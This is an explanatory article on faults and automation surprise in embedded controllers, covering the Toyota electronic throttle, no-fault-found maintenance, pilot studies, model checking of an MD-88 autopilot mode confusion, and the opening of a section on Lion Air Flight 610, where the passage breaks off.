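# Automation surprise and the diagnosis of faults in embedded control systems

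## What an embedded controller does, and what it shows when it fails

An embedded controller is a computer built into a machine. It reads sensors, runs fixed software and drives the machine's moving or electrical parts. Aircraft, cars, trains, tractors and spacecraft all depend on embedded controllers. Most users don't think about the controller until the machine behaves unexpectedly or develops a fault that nobody can explain. These problems often occur together, but a controller can surprise its operator while every part of it works correctly, or have a defect for months without surprising anyone. Both problems are hard to resolve because a controller holds far more information about its own condition than it gives the people around it.

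### One control loop: the electronic throttle

In a car with an electronic throttle, the accelerator pedal is an input to a computer, and no cable connects it to the engine. Such a system needs sensors and actuators. *Finding faults* (Dowdeswell, Sinha and MacDonell, 2020) defines a sensor as a device that turns a physical quantity into an electrical signal, and an actuator as one that uses an electrical signal to change something in the world, usually by moving it. Here the sensors measure the pedal's position, and the actuator is a small motor that turns the throttle valve, a flap that regulates how much air enters the engine.

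NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) describes one of these systems, the Toyota Camry's, in detail. When the driver presses the pedal, two sensors each send a voltage to the engine control module. Both voltages rise as the pedal goes down, but one starts 0.8 volts above the other, so the gap between them is known when both sensors work properly. Converters turn the voltages into numbers. The main processor calculates a target angle for the valve from the pedal position and four other functions: idle speed, cruise control, gear shifting and stability control. It sends the motor 500 pulses a second, and the width of the pulses sets the current. The motor turns the valve against a pair of springs. Two more sensors measure the valve's actual angle, and the processor completes the feedback loop by comparing that angle with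 the target and correcting the current.

A controller can respond differently to the same input depending on its mode, which is what engineers call a state with its own rules for responding to input. When cruise control is off and the driver lifts a foot from the accelerator, the throttle closes, and the module cuts the fuel if the engine is still turning faster than about 2,500 revolutions per minute. When cruise control is on, the throttle stays as far open as the set speed requires, and the software suspends the fuel cut. The effect of a button can also depend on how long the driver holds it. On the Camry, tapping "resume" while cruising adds 1.6 km/h to the set speed, while holding it for more than 0.6 seconds makes the car accelerate until the driver lets go.

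The module also runs checks on itself and its surroundings. A built-in test is a check that a unit runs on itself and reports as pass or fail. The Camry's software checks that each pedal voltage is in a valid range, that the two voltages agree, that the valve reaches the correct angle, and that the motor doesn't draw too much current. If a check fails, the module usually stores a fault code, a number or message that identifies that check.

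A watchdog timer guards against software that has stopped or jammed by resetting the processor unless the software keeps restarting the timer. In the Camry, the lowest-priority task restarts it. That task runs only when everything more urgent has finished, so a jam almost anywhere will let the timer run out. During the reset, the throttle motor gets no drive and the springs return the valve to 6.5 degrees from closed, slightly more open than idling requires. The watchdog can't catch a program that computes the wrong angle on schedule, because that program will keep restarting the timer.

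When a check fails, stopping the engine is not always safe, since a car stranded in traffic is also a hazard. Many controllers therefore have degraded modes, which reduce power or limit functions. Drivers call this limp mode, and tractor mechanics call it derating. NASA lists five fail-safe responses in the Camry.

| What the module detects | What the car can still do |
|---|---|
| One pedal sensor has failed | Drive slowly on the other sensor, with the throttle normally limited to about 15 degrees of opening |
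| Both pedal sensors have failed | Idle, and creep at idle speed |
| A throttle sensor or the throttle motor has failed | Run a little above idle, with the valve on its springs and engine speed governed by fuel and ignition |
| The pedal is up but the engine exceeds 2,500 rpm | Keep running; fuel stops until the speed falls to 1,100 rpm |
| A processor has failed, or the valve is stuck and too much air flows in | Nothing; the engine stops |

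Limp mode is a controller's correct response to a fault, although it feels like a breakdown to a driver who loses power on a motorway. The controller is limiting the engine's power, so a mechanic who looks for the cause of the power loss inside the engine will be looking in the wrong place.

### Faults, failures and symptoms that travel

Ordinary speech uses "fault" and "failure" interchangeably, but diagnosis distinguishes a fault, which is a defect or disturbance inside the system, from a failure, which is the wrong behaviour seen from outside. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) adds a term between them, the error, which is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. For example, a corroded connector is a fault, and the false pedal position it puts into memory is an error. If the car then hesitates when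 the driver wants to pull out, the hesitation is a failure.

The chain often breaks off early. A wrong number may sit in memory until the next reading overwrites it, and nobody outside will ever know. A mistake in a line of code stays dormant until some input makes that line run. (Usage does vary: Dowdeswell and colleagues call the unacceptable behaviour itself a fault, so a reader who moves between papers has to check.)

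The chain can also continue from one unit to the next. Suppose unit B relies on data from unit A. An error inside A doesn't affect B while it stays inside A. Once the error reaches A's output, A has failed, and B receives bad data, which for B is an external fault. B may then fail too, perhaps in a way that looks nothing like the original problem. The Camry's cruise control is an example. It cancels by itself if the software finds an abnormality in the electronic throttle or a contradiction between the two pedal sensors, and the table of cancellation rules in NASA's study lists no code for this kind of cancellation. The driver complains about the cruise control, so the mechanic starts by checking the cruise-control switch, although it isn't faulty.

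Aircraft mechanics face the same problem at greater expense. Aviation Today (2005) describes mechanics removing flight computers that show a fault caused by another unit. Built-in tests are of limited help because a unit that tests its inputs can detect a bad input without identifying the cause. The sensor or wire may have failed, or a connector pin may have spread just enough to lose contact when the engine vibrates.

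### Surprise without a fault

An automation surprise occurs when an automated system does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator expected. The idea comes from work with airline pilots, and *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) applies it to crews surprised by what the autopilot and its related systems do or fail to do. An automation surprise does not require a fault. NASA's team read some complaints of unintended acceleration from drivers who had been climbing a hill on cruise control. The engine had sped up and the gearbox had shifted down to hold the set speed. Other cars were slowing on the slope, as cars tend to do when a person works the pedal, so each driver felt that the car had accelerated on its own. A mechanic testing such a car would find no fault, because the cruise control was working correctly.

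Woods and Sarter trace automation surprises to a gap between what the operator thinks the system has been set to do and what it will do. The gap can result from a wrong input or from an indirect mode change, in which the system switches modes because of its own logic and sensor readings, with no command from the operator just before. Crews tend to discover the gap from the aircraft's behaviour and seldom from the displays, for instance when the aircraft flies past the point where it should have begun to descend. By then, there may be little time to recover. They consider the risk greatest when a system acts without a fresh instruction, gives weak feedback about what it is doing, and has an operator who only partly understands how it works.

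They also record that designers, when shown such cases, replied that the system "performed as designed". This can be true, and it rules out one kind of fault, but it doesn't explain the surprise, because what the operator could see is also part of the design.

### Three people and what each can see

Operators learn of faults through the displays and the machine's behaviour. In a car, the main display for faults is a single warning lamp. According to the California Air Resources Board, whose rules govern these diagnostics in California, the lamp notifies the operator of a malfunction and the stored codes identify it. TransportPolicy.net's guide *US: On Board Diagnostics* explains that when a car first detects an emissions-related fault, it leaves the lamp off and stores only a "pending" code and a freeze frame, which is a snapshot of engine data from that moment. The lamp comes on if the car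 detects the fault again the next time it runs the check.

The mechanic arrives later and works from fault codes and test results, some of which may be gone by then. If the next check finds no fault, the car erases the pending code and, under rule text that the California Air Resources Board proposed in 2021, the freeze frame too. A fault that appears on one drive but not the next can therefore leave no record. People also erase codes. According to the Bureau of Automotive Repair's *Permanent Diagnostic Trouble Codes*, disconnecting the battery or using a scan tool clears an ordinary code, but a permanent code, which newer cars also store, clears only after a repair and enough driving for the car to repeat the check.

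Clearing a code to see whether it returns is a sensible test, but the code can stay away while the fault remains. NASA's engineers put a particular partial short circuit between the Camry's two pedal signals. The module stored a code, lit the lamp and entered limp mode. When they cleared the code without removing the short, neither the code nor the lamp came back.

The design engineer has by far the fullest view of the controller, with access to source code, design documents and any recordings the machine made. Source code shows everything the software could do, but finding out what it did on a particular occasion requires a trace, a time-ordered record of the software's actions, and many controllers do not keep one. NASA's team had the Camry's source code but observed that neither the car nor any diagnostic tool had a way to capture the state of the software before an event. An engineer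 in that position has only the driver's account and a design in which the reported behaviour should not occur, and can be as surprised as the driver.

### Twenty flags and forty codes

Fault codes can leave out most of the information about a controller's internal state. A controller with 20 yes-or-no flags, such as "brake pressed", "cruise engaged" and "left sensor valid", has 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, possible states. If it has 40 fault codes and stores at most one at a time, a mechanic using a scan tool can get only 41 different results, including "no code". Each result covers more than 25,000 states on average.

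Real controllers can store several codes at once, which makes many more answers possible, so the main limit is how many flags the checks read rather than how many codes there are. If the checks read only 8 of the 20 flags, there can be at most 2<sup>8</sup>, or 256, different answers, however many codes the designers define. Each answer fits at least 4,096 states, because the other 12 flags could have any values.

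The example exaggerates the problem, since many of the million states can never occur and most of the others are healthy. Healthy states can share the result "no code" without harm. Diagnosis suffers when a faulty state gives the same result as a healthy one, or when two faults that need different repairs share a code. On the 2002 Camry, the code P1120 covered seven conditions of the pedal sensors, including a low voltage on either sensor, a high voltage on either, and a disagreement between the two. Later models had a separate code for each of the seven. The software could already tell these conditions apart, but the shared code did not identify which one had occurred. Flags also describe only one moment. Two controllers can reach the same state through different sequences of events, and a list of codes will not show the difference unless something recorded the order.

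### No fault found

When a mechanic removes a unit because of a reported failure and the unit then passes every test, the workshop records "no fault found". *No Fault Found Events in Maintenance Engineering Part 1* (Khan, Phillips and colleagues, 2014) describes how this usually happens. A built-in test raises an alarm, often without further diagnostic detail. The mechanic replaces the suspect unit and sends it to a workshop, which cannot reproduce the symptom with its standard equipment. The unit goes back into stock as serviceable. Khan and colleagues find causes throughout this process, including loose connectors, weak solder joints, poor fault reports, short turnaround times and bench tests that cover too little.

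The label records the result of a test, which does not establish that the unit was healthy, let alone the machine. The fault may be in the wiring that stayed in the aircraft. It may also be what Avižienis and colleagues call elusive, which means that nobody can systematically reproduce the conditions that trigger it, unlike a solid fault, which appears every time.

Faults that vanish at power-off are especially likely to end with this label. A brief disturbance may change a value in a controller's working memory, or two tasks may happen to run in an unlucky order, and the controller begins to misbehave. The wrong value exists only in memory that loses its contents without power, so the mechanic erases the evidence by unplugging the unit to remove it. On the bench, the controller restarts from its initial values, at room temperature, without vibration, and connected to test equipment instead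 of the devices it normally works with. It passes, and the result is correct for those conditions. A bench test may also miss a software mistake, because every unit of that type has the same mistake and the test was probably written to accept them all.

Often nobody removes the unit and examines it on a bench. Louis Ungar, in a paper on electronic testing, gives the everyday example of a computer that hangs and that someone "repairs" by restarting it. Airbus (2022) describes an A320 whose crew saw a pitch control warning from one of its two elevator and aileron computers on several successive flights. Ground checks did not show the fault, and each time the mechanics reset the computer and released the aircraft. Then the other computer developed a pitch fault as well. With both affected, the flight controls dropped into a degraded mode that lacks most of the automatic protections. The crew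 had extra monitoring to do and landed safely.

Airbus explains that the resets may have cleared the indication but not the failure. In its troubleshooting manual, it tells mechanics to work through the fault-isolation steps after three occurrences, even if no ground test has confirmed the failure. Airbus also wants every reset recorded, because a computer that needs repeated resets may have a permanent fault.

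## Airline autopilots: the studies of automation surprise and a way to find surprises in advance

The A320 crew with the recurring pitch warning may have had a faulty computer. Most research on automation surprise, however, concerns crews who could not tell what the aircraft would do next even though their computers worked correctly.

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying difficulty in 1983 in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who must also watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Because the machine does the routine work, the operator gets little practice at manual control and has weaker skills when the most difficult situations arise.

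Earl Wiener, who studied airline cockpits for NASA, surveyed volunteer pilots of the Boeing 757 in 1986 and 1987. The 757 was an early "glass cockpit" airliner, in which screens replaced many of the dials. After more than a year on the aircraft, about 55% of the pilots agreed that the automation still surprised them, and about 20% agreed that it had modes or features they did not understand. Sarter and Woods (1993) reproduce these results in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*. Wiener reported that the most common questions in these cockpits were "What is it doing?", "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?" He called equipment "clumsy automation" if it saves work when the crew has little to do and adds work when the crew is busy.

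By 1997 the subject had its own handbook chapter, "Automation Surprises", by Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings.

### Three conditions that make surprises likely

Much of this research concerns the flight management system, a computer that can fly a planned route from take-off to landing. On the Boeing 737-300, pilots type the route, with its altitudes and speeds, into a keyboard unit whose small screen shows one page of data at a time. For quick changes, they use the mode control panel, a set of knobs and buttons for choosing a heading, speed, altitude or rate of climb. Another display shows the active modes as short labels.

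Woods and Sarter name three conditions for surprise: the system acts without a fresh command, feedback is weak, and the pilot's mental model of how the system behaves has a gap. All three can be present when a pilot sets too steep a climb on the 737-300. To protect the airspeed, the system switches from the mode that holds the chosen rate of climb to another mode, and the rate may change sharply although nobody has touched a control. A pilot who doesn't know about this protection has no reason to expect the change, and the display marks it only with a new label. One pilot told Woods and Sarter that "changes can always sneak in unless you stare at it".

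Weak feedback also lets gaps in a pilot's mental model persist, because pilots can't correct a wrong idea if they never see what the system did. All the data may be available in the cockpit, but to use them a pilot has to know when to look, find the right display or page, and combine several readings into one conclusion while flying the aircraft.

The crash of an A320 at Bangalore in 1990 involved a mode change of this kind. Sarter and Woods write that the pilot selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude set earlier. Inside that band, selecting a lower altitude also switches the autopilot to a mode called "open descent", which puts the engines at idle and maintains speed by descending. This mode also ignores any altitude limits programmed for the approach. The crew realised what had happened only 10 seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines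 at idle. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot didn't realise the aircraft had entered the band, so had no reason to check the mode labels after turning the knob.

### What pilots could predict and what they noticed

Wiener's percentages showed that surprises were common but not what they consisted of. Sarter and Woods therefore sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the 737-300 for one airline, asking them to describe particular incidents. Of the 135 who replied, 45% agreed that the system still had modes and features they didn't understand.

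Rejected data entries produced 54 reports, more than any other problem. The fleet was running three slightly different versions of the software, so a format that worked on one aircraft could fail on the next, and the message "Invalid Entry" did not help the pilot find the correct format. Another 38 reports concerned how the system calculates a climb or descent, and 28 concerned mode changes that the pilot had not commanded. There were too few replies to estimate how often each problem occurs in service, but the reports show how varied the problems are.

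In one of the reported descents, air traffic control had told the crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. The crew complied but forgot to change the cruising altitude in the computer. When the aircraft reached the point where it should have started down, it stayed level, and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots while the pilots worked out why. They then started the descent themselves, and the computer put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet a minute to return to the planned path. The computer had followed its rules throughout, but with the old cruising altitude.

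Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews train for the 737-300. Pilots soon learned the steps for standard tasks, but in later sessions they still had trouble with how the parts of the system worked together. Some could describe how the automatic throttle behaved in a normal take-off but couldn't apply that knowledge to an abandoned one, an example of what psychologists call inert knowledge.

The two researchers then built an experiment around the problems that pilots had reported. Twenty airline pilots each flew an hour-long flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a training simulator, with an instructor as copilot. Fourteen already flew the 737-300 in regular airline service and averaged about 1,000 hours in glass cockpits. The other six were finishing their training. During quiet periods, the researchers asked the pilots what the system would do next or how they would handle an unusual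 event. Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with any one of the main routine tasks, such as changing the route or setting up an approach, but the pilots did much worse in unusual situations.

| What the researchers asked | What the 20 pilots answered |
|---|---|
| How would you abandon the take-off at 40 knots? | 4 included the essential step of disconnecting the automatic throttle; 16 left it out |
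| Which mode labels will appear during the take-off run? | 5 named both of the main ones, 12 named one and 3 named none |
| When does the mode for abandoning a landing become available? | 5 knew the altitude, 8 knew only that it depended on altitude, and 7 did not know or guessed wrongly |
| How do you leave the approach mode once the aircraft is following the runway's radio beams? | 3 knew all three ways, 3 knew two, 7 mixed methods that work with methods that don't, and 7 knew none |

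The first question matters because, below 64 knots, the automatic throttle drives the throttle levers towards take-off power. If a pilot pulls them back without disconnecting the system, they will move forward again while the pilot is trying to stop. Above 64 knots, the levers stay where the pilot puts them. One of the four pilots who answered correctly was following what he took to be standard procedure and did not know the reason for it.

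No pilot actually abandoned a take-off, so the answers are better evidence of what the pilots knew than of what they would do. Two pilots said they would hold the levers back by hand in case the levers moved. That would work, although Sarter and Woods doubted that a pilot who did not understand the system would think of it in time.

The researchers introduced one failure during the simulated flight. At about 3,000 feet on the approach, they removed the signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. The related symbols disappeared from the main display, and some pilots took several minutes to notice even though they were looking at the display. Sarter and Woods conclude that removing a symbol is a poor way to alert pilots to a fault.

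Many pilots were also unaware of the gaps in their knowledge. One said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Ordinary flying doesn't reveal these gaps, because pilots can use a few familiar modes for years and rarely encounter situations where the others matter.

### Newer aircraft and everyday flights

The A320 gave its automation more authority than earlier airliners did. Sarter and Woods (2000), in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, ran simulations of complete A320 flights and found that automation surprises and mode errors still occurred. A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode but is wrong in the mode the system is in. They also saw more opportunities for pilots to intervene late or not at all when the system was doing something undesirable. They suggest that greater autonomy may be the reason. A system that carries out long sequences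 without instructions can go wrong without a mistaken input at the time, in which case the pilot's error is failing to intervene.

Pilots can detect a problem without understanding it. Nikolic and Sarter (2005), in *Beyond Automation Surprises*, had twelve Boeing 747-400 pilots fly a one-hour simulated flight with a copilot working for the researchers. The flight included events likely to expose gaps in the pilots' knowledge of the automation. The pilots completed it successfully, but poor feedback delayed their detection of disturbances, which made the disturbances more severe. They seldom tried to diagnose the cause, partly because they lacked the knowledge and the time. A crew that restores the flight path without learning why it changed will have little to tell a mechanic after landing.

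Simulator studies use events that researchers chose for their difficulty, so they can't show how common surprises are on ordinary flights. In *Models of Automation Surprise*, De Boer and Dekker (2017) used questionnaires about the most recent surprise experienced by each of 200 airline pilots, mostly Dutch. They estimated that each pilot had about three surprises a year. In 90% of cases the aircraft did not enter an undesired state, and one case led to damage. A pilot could therefore expect an event serious enough to report about once every three years.

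The rare serious cases still matter. A Flight Safety Foundation task force examined 76 approach and landing accidents and serious incidents from 1984 to 1997 and found that inadequate interaction between the crew and the automatic flight systems was a causal factor in 20% of them. That category also includes crews who operated the equipment badly without being surprised by it.

De Boer and Dekker used the questionnaire to compare two explanations of automation surprise. Parasuraman and Manzey had proposed that operators come to trust a reliable system too much and stop checking it. On this account, a single contradiction can reduce trust considerably, and De Boer and Dekker reasoned that pilots would often need an alarm or a colleague to reveal the problem. Rankin, Woltjer and Field had proposed that pilots interpret what they see through their current understanding of the situation and revise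 that understanding only when the mismatch becomes too large. Pilots could then notice the problem by themselves and go on trusting the system, and the surprise would usually occur because they did not know how the automation behaves in that situation.

De Boer and Dekker concluded that the results favoured the second explanation. Of the 180 pilots who described a surprise, 59% said their trust had not changed, and only 9% reported a drop in the upper half of the scale. Among those who said how the surprise was discovered, 89% had noticed it themselves, 7% credited an alerting system and 5% credited the other pilot.

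The finding on trust is useful, although some cases have a simple explanation. One pilot wrote that the reason for the aircraft's behaviour was clear and that the surprise lasted only a fraction of a second, which gives little reason to trust the system less. The finding on detection is weaker. The questionnaire covered moments when pilots had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", so it could hardly pick up a mode change that nobody noticed.

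The evidence on causes is weaker still. Pilots blamed a system malfunction in 63% of the 180 events. De Boer and Dekker count these answers as a lack of understanding, because aircraft systems are so reliable, but they did not examine the systems involved. They report too much trust as 12% of the 315 causes that pilots listed. Measured as a share of events, as malfunctions were, it is 21%. They report lack of knowledge about the aircraft's systems as 19%. If that is also a share of events, pilots blamed too much trust slightly more often than lack of knowledge.

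What airlines should do depends on which explanation is right. Pilots need practice in checking the automation if the problem is trust, but if it is understanding, they need practice with ambiguous situations and a better account of how the modes interact. Woods and Sarter found training departments so short of time that some taught a basic set of modes and left pilots to learn the rest, including the hardest parts, alone in service. Woods and Sarter also want fewer modes, and displays that draw attention to mode changes and show what the system will do next. The US Federal Aviation Administration spent two years reviewing modern cockpits and concluded that automated aircraft often surprise their pilots, but the aviation journalist David Learmount reported that it could not find a single solution.

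### A climb through 5,000 feet

A case from a NASA simulator study shows how a few correct responses by an autopilot can add up to a surprise. Twenty-two airline crews flew two-hour missions in simulators of the DC-9 and the related MD-88 airliner. Everett Palmer of NASA described several times when a crew missed its assigned altitude, and called one the "kill-the-capture bust". A "bust" is pilots' slang for flying through an assigned altitude, possibly into airspace that controllers have given to another aircraft. Rushby (2002) retells and analyses the case in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*.

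The MD-88's autopilot has a pitch mode, which determines how the aircraft climbs or holds its height. In vertical-speed mode, the aircraft climbs at a rate the pilot sets on a dial. In airspeed mode, it climbs at whatever rate maintains the chosen airspeed. In altitude-hold mode, it stays level. Separately, the pilot can arm "altitude capture", which makes the aircraft stop climbing at a chosen altitude. If capture isn't armed, the aircraft climbs past that altitude.

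An aircraft can't stop climbing instantly, so the autopilot has another pitch mode for levelling off smoothly. The autopilot enters this mode by itself when the aircraft gets close to the chosen altitude, and at that moment it disarms altitude capture. Disarming it normally makes no difference, because the autopilot levels the aircraft off at the chosen altitude and then switches to altitude hold.

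The simulated aircraft was level at 2,100 feet when the crew received clearance to climb to 5,000. The captain set 5,000 in the altitude window, which armed capture, and chose a climb rate of about 2,000 feet a minute. As the aircraft passed 4,000 feet with capture still armed, he pressed the button for airspeed mode. Three seconds later, the autopilot entered the levelling-off mode and disarmed capture. On the display of active modes, one window changed to the new pitch mode and the window that had shown capture as armed went blank.

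A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical-speed wheel to about 4,000 feet a minute. If he had done so a moment earlier, the aircraft would have climbed faster and still levelled off at 5,000. Instead, this took the autopilot out of the levelling-off mode and back into vertical-speed mode. Capture was no longer armed, so nothing was left to stop the climb. Better labels might have helped in the seconds that followed, but not at that instant, because a tenth of a second is too short for anyone to read a display and stop turning the wheel.

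As the aircraft passed 5,000 feet, the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." He pressed altitude hold, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet with an altitude warning sounding. He had seen from the altitude that something was wrong and recovered, but he misdiagnosed the cause. Capture had armed when he set the altitude, and the autopilot had disarmed it later. A mechanic who took his remark as a fault report would have tested the arming function and found that it worked.

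Many pilots would have trouble explaining such an event even with time to think. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, gave airline pilots written cases in which a working autopilot did something unexpected. In one, the aircraft was about to level off when air traffic control assigned an altitude below the aircraft. The pilot set the new altitude, but the aircraft kept climbing. Of 89 pilots, 49% gave only acceptable explanations and 42% gave no acceptable ones. Neither rank nor flying hours predicted how well pilots did across the cases.

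The kind of case mattered more. When the aircraft overshot a turn towards the runway, 83% could explain it, since a pilot flying by hand can overshoot for the same reasons. Only 21% could explain why a correctly programmed descent had missed its altitude restrictions, since the explanation depends on calculations that the computer doesn't show. Mauro and colleagues point out that altitude capture also has no equivalent in manual flight, so pilots can't work out its rules from flying experience.

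### Two state machines and one search

Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, wanted a way to find such surprises before a crew ran into them. He described both the autopilot and the pilot's expectations of it as state machines. A state machine is a list of the conditions a system can be in, with rules for how each event moves it from one condition to another. If the two machines receive the same events but reach conditions that don't match, the autopilot could surprise the pilot.

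His model of the autopilot has two variables: the pitch mode, which has four possible values, and whether altitude capture is armed. His model of the pilot has one: whether the pilot expects the aircraft to stop at the chosen altitude. The pilot knows that the pitch mode controls how the aircraft climbs, and that capture, once armed, stays armed until the aircraft reaches the chosen altitude or the pilot cancels it. The pilot model omits the levelling-off mode, which could be a sensible simplification. The following rules govern both models.

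| Event | Change in the autopilot | Change in the pilot's expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot selects vertical speed, airspeed or altitude hold | Pitch mode changes to the one selected | None |
| Pilot presses the capture button | Capture changes from disarmed to armed, or back | Changes in the same way |
| Aircraft nears the chosen altitude | If capture is armed, pitch mode changes to levelling off and capture disarms | None |
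| Aircraft reaches the chosen altitude | If it is levelling off or capture is armed, pitch mode changes to altitude hold and capture disarms | Pilot no longer expects a level-off, because it has happened |

Rushby then stated what agreement between the two would mean. The autopilot is going to stop the climb if capture is armed or if the pitch mode is levelling off. The pilot's expectation must be true exactly when that condition is true:

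expects level-off = (capture armed) or (pitch mode is levelling off)

A program called Murφ, developed at Stanford University, did the checking. It starts from the initial state, applies every rule that can apply, checks the statement in each new state, and repeats from there. It stops when it has visited every reachable state or found one where the statement is false, in which case it prints the steps that led there. This method is called model checking, and engineers have also used it on spacecraft software.

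Murφ took 0.24 seconds on an ordinary computer of the time to find the following sequence.

| Step | Pitch mode | Capture armed? | Will the autopilot level off? | Does the pilot expect it to? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | No |
| Pilot arms capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | Levelling off | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | **No** | **Yes** |

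The last row shows the captain's situation when he turned the wheel. Murφ had no information about the simulator flight; it reached this situation because the two sets of rules allow it.

### Repairs that caused new surprises

Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety, had already analysed the case with Palmer. Leveson kept a list of about 15 design features that tend to confuse operators, including mode changes without a command, and they searched a formal description of the autopilot for these features by hand. They found the same problem and proposed that capture should stay armed while the aircraft levels off and disarm only when the autopilot enters altitude hold.

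When Rushby put this repair into his model, Murφ found a different mismatch. Suppose the pilot arms capture and then presses altitude hold during the climb, perhaps to wait at an intermediate height. The repaired autopilot disarms capture at once, but the pilot still expects capture to apply when the climb resumes. Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might conflict with other design goals, but had not reported this conflict.

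Rushby changed the rule so that altitude hold would suspend capture without cancelling it, but Murφ found another problem. If the pilot presses the capture button again during levelling-off, capture disarms and the pilot expects the climb to continue, but the aircraft levels off anyway. Rushby's simplest fix made the autopilot ignore the button in that mode. Murφ then searched the whole model and found no mismatch.

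The two later mismatches are the best evidence that the method can find surprises in advance, because nobody had to experience them first. The original mismatch is weaker evidence, because Rushby knew which part of the autopilot to model from the trouble a crew had already had with it. Campos and Harrison (2001) point out that both the manual analysis and Rushby's were retrospective and drew on experience from flight simulations.

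He also used the model to test a display. He added an event in which the pilot misremembers whether capture is armed, and Murφ found many mismatches. He then gave the autopilot a light that shows when capture is armed, and had the pilot check it before every action. The pilot's expectation was then correct after every action, even if it had been wrong before. This result depends on the pilot checking the light every time, but Sarter and Woods had seen pilots miss a change even on a display they were looking at.

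Rushby proposes several other uses. An analyst could turn an operating manual into a state machine and check whether the manual matches the real system. An analyst could also compare the expectations of an A320 pilot with the rules of the larger A340 to find what a conversion course should teach. If even the simplest adequate pilot model needs many states, the system may be too complex for people to operate reliably.

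### What the search cannot cover

The result depends on the accuracy of the two descriptions. Rushby says he does not know whether his rules match the real DC-9 or MD-88 autopilot, because he wanted to explain a method rather than assess a product. A manufacturer could use its own specification, but the search would still miss any mistake in the software that is absent from the specification.

The pilot's mental model is harder to get right, because nobody can read it directly and pilots differ. Rushby answers that the method is meant to find problems, not to prove that there are none. If a design conflicts with an expectation that the training material encourages, it deserves attention whether or not every pilot holds that expectation. This is a good reason to take seriously any mismatch the search finds. Finding none means much less, because the search covers only the expectation that the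 analyst thought to write down.

The main technical limit is the size of the model. Rushby's model allows 4 × 2 × 2, or 16, combinations of its three variables, and only 7 of them can occur in the final design. Each extra yes-or-no variable doubles the number of combinations, and numerical quantities increase it much faster. If the model recorded altitude in whole feet from 0 to 5,000, the 16 combinations would become 80,016, and adding airspeed and climb rate would multiply that number further. In 2002, tools that listed states one by one could routinely search tens of millions. Other tools handled far more by representing many states with a single formula, but a complete airliner's software would have too many states for either kind.

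Analysts therefore leave details out of their models. Rushby replaced altitude with two events, "near" and "arrived", because nothing else about altitude affects the mode changes. His model even allows the aircraft to arrive before it is near. This looseness can produce false alarms, which the analyst has to recognise and remove, but it can't make the analysis miss a mismatch of the kind Rushby was looking for, because the model includes everything the real aircraft can do as well as some things it can't.

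The model also doesn't represent time. The mode change and the captain's adjustment were a tenth of a second apart, but the model would give the same sequence if they were ten seconds apart. The search can show that a surprise is possible, but not how likely it is or whether a crew would have time to recover.

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, have reason to object to a model that represents the pilot as one yes-or-no variable and leaves out whether the pilot is tired, busy or distracted. Woods and Sarter argue that human performance depends on context and that studying people apart from their tools and tasks is misleading. For their 1993 experiment, Sarter and Woods rejected a strict laboratory study because they wanted pilots to have several tasks at once and to feel the pace of a real flight.

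Rushby accepts most of this. He writes that his method can't help with operators who can't recall the right mental model or who have too much to attend to. He presents it as an addition to human-factors work, which supplies the expectations worth testing. With Judith Crow and Palmer he had already written *An Automated Method to Detect Potential Mode Confusions* (1999), which avoids mathematical logic so that human-factors specialists can follow it. He argues for adding the method because a test pilot, though far more realistic than a state machine, can fly only a small fraction of the possible sequences, while the search covers all of them for a very simple model of a pilot. He notes that in hardware and communications design, searching a simplified model completely tends to find more problems than testing part of the real system. Whether the same is true of cockpits is an open question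 that his small example can't settle.

In *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013) later combined model checking with a simulation of pilots and automation acting over time. They wanted designers to find potential surprises early in the design process.

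## Lion Air Flight 610: maintenance that could not find the faulty sensor

The autopilot in Rushby's example followed its rules with correct inputs. The automation on the Boeing 737 MAX that flew as Lion Air Flight 610 also followed its rules, but one of the aircraft's sensors read 21 degrees too high. Neither of the aircraft's last two crews identified the cause, nor did the mechanic who worked on it between their flights. On 29 October 2018 it crashed into the Java Sea about 11 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The fullest account is the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee.

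### One reading, several systems

The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If it becomes too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. The 737 MAX measures this angle with a sensor on each side of the nose, each of which has a small vane. Inside each sensor, two devices called resolvers separately measure how far the vane has turned. One sends the angle to a stall-warning computer and the other sends it to an air-data unit, which uses it with air pressure to calculate speed and altitude.

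A wrong angle-of-attack reading on the left can therefore make the captain's speed and altitude readings wrong too. It can also trigger several warnings, none of which refers to the angle of attack. A "disagree" message appears if the two pilots' speeds differ by more than 5 knots, or their altitudes by more than 200 feet, for over five seconds. The stall-warning computer may start the stick shaker, a motor that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. Another system changes how heavy the column feels at high angles of attack, and a feel-pressure light comes on if that system runs for more than 30 seconds.

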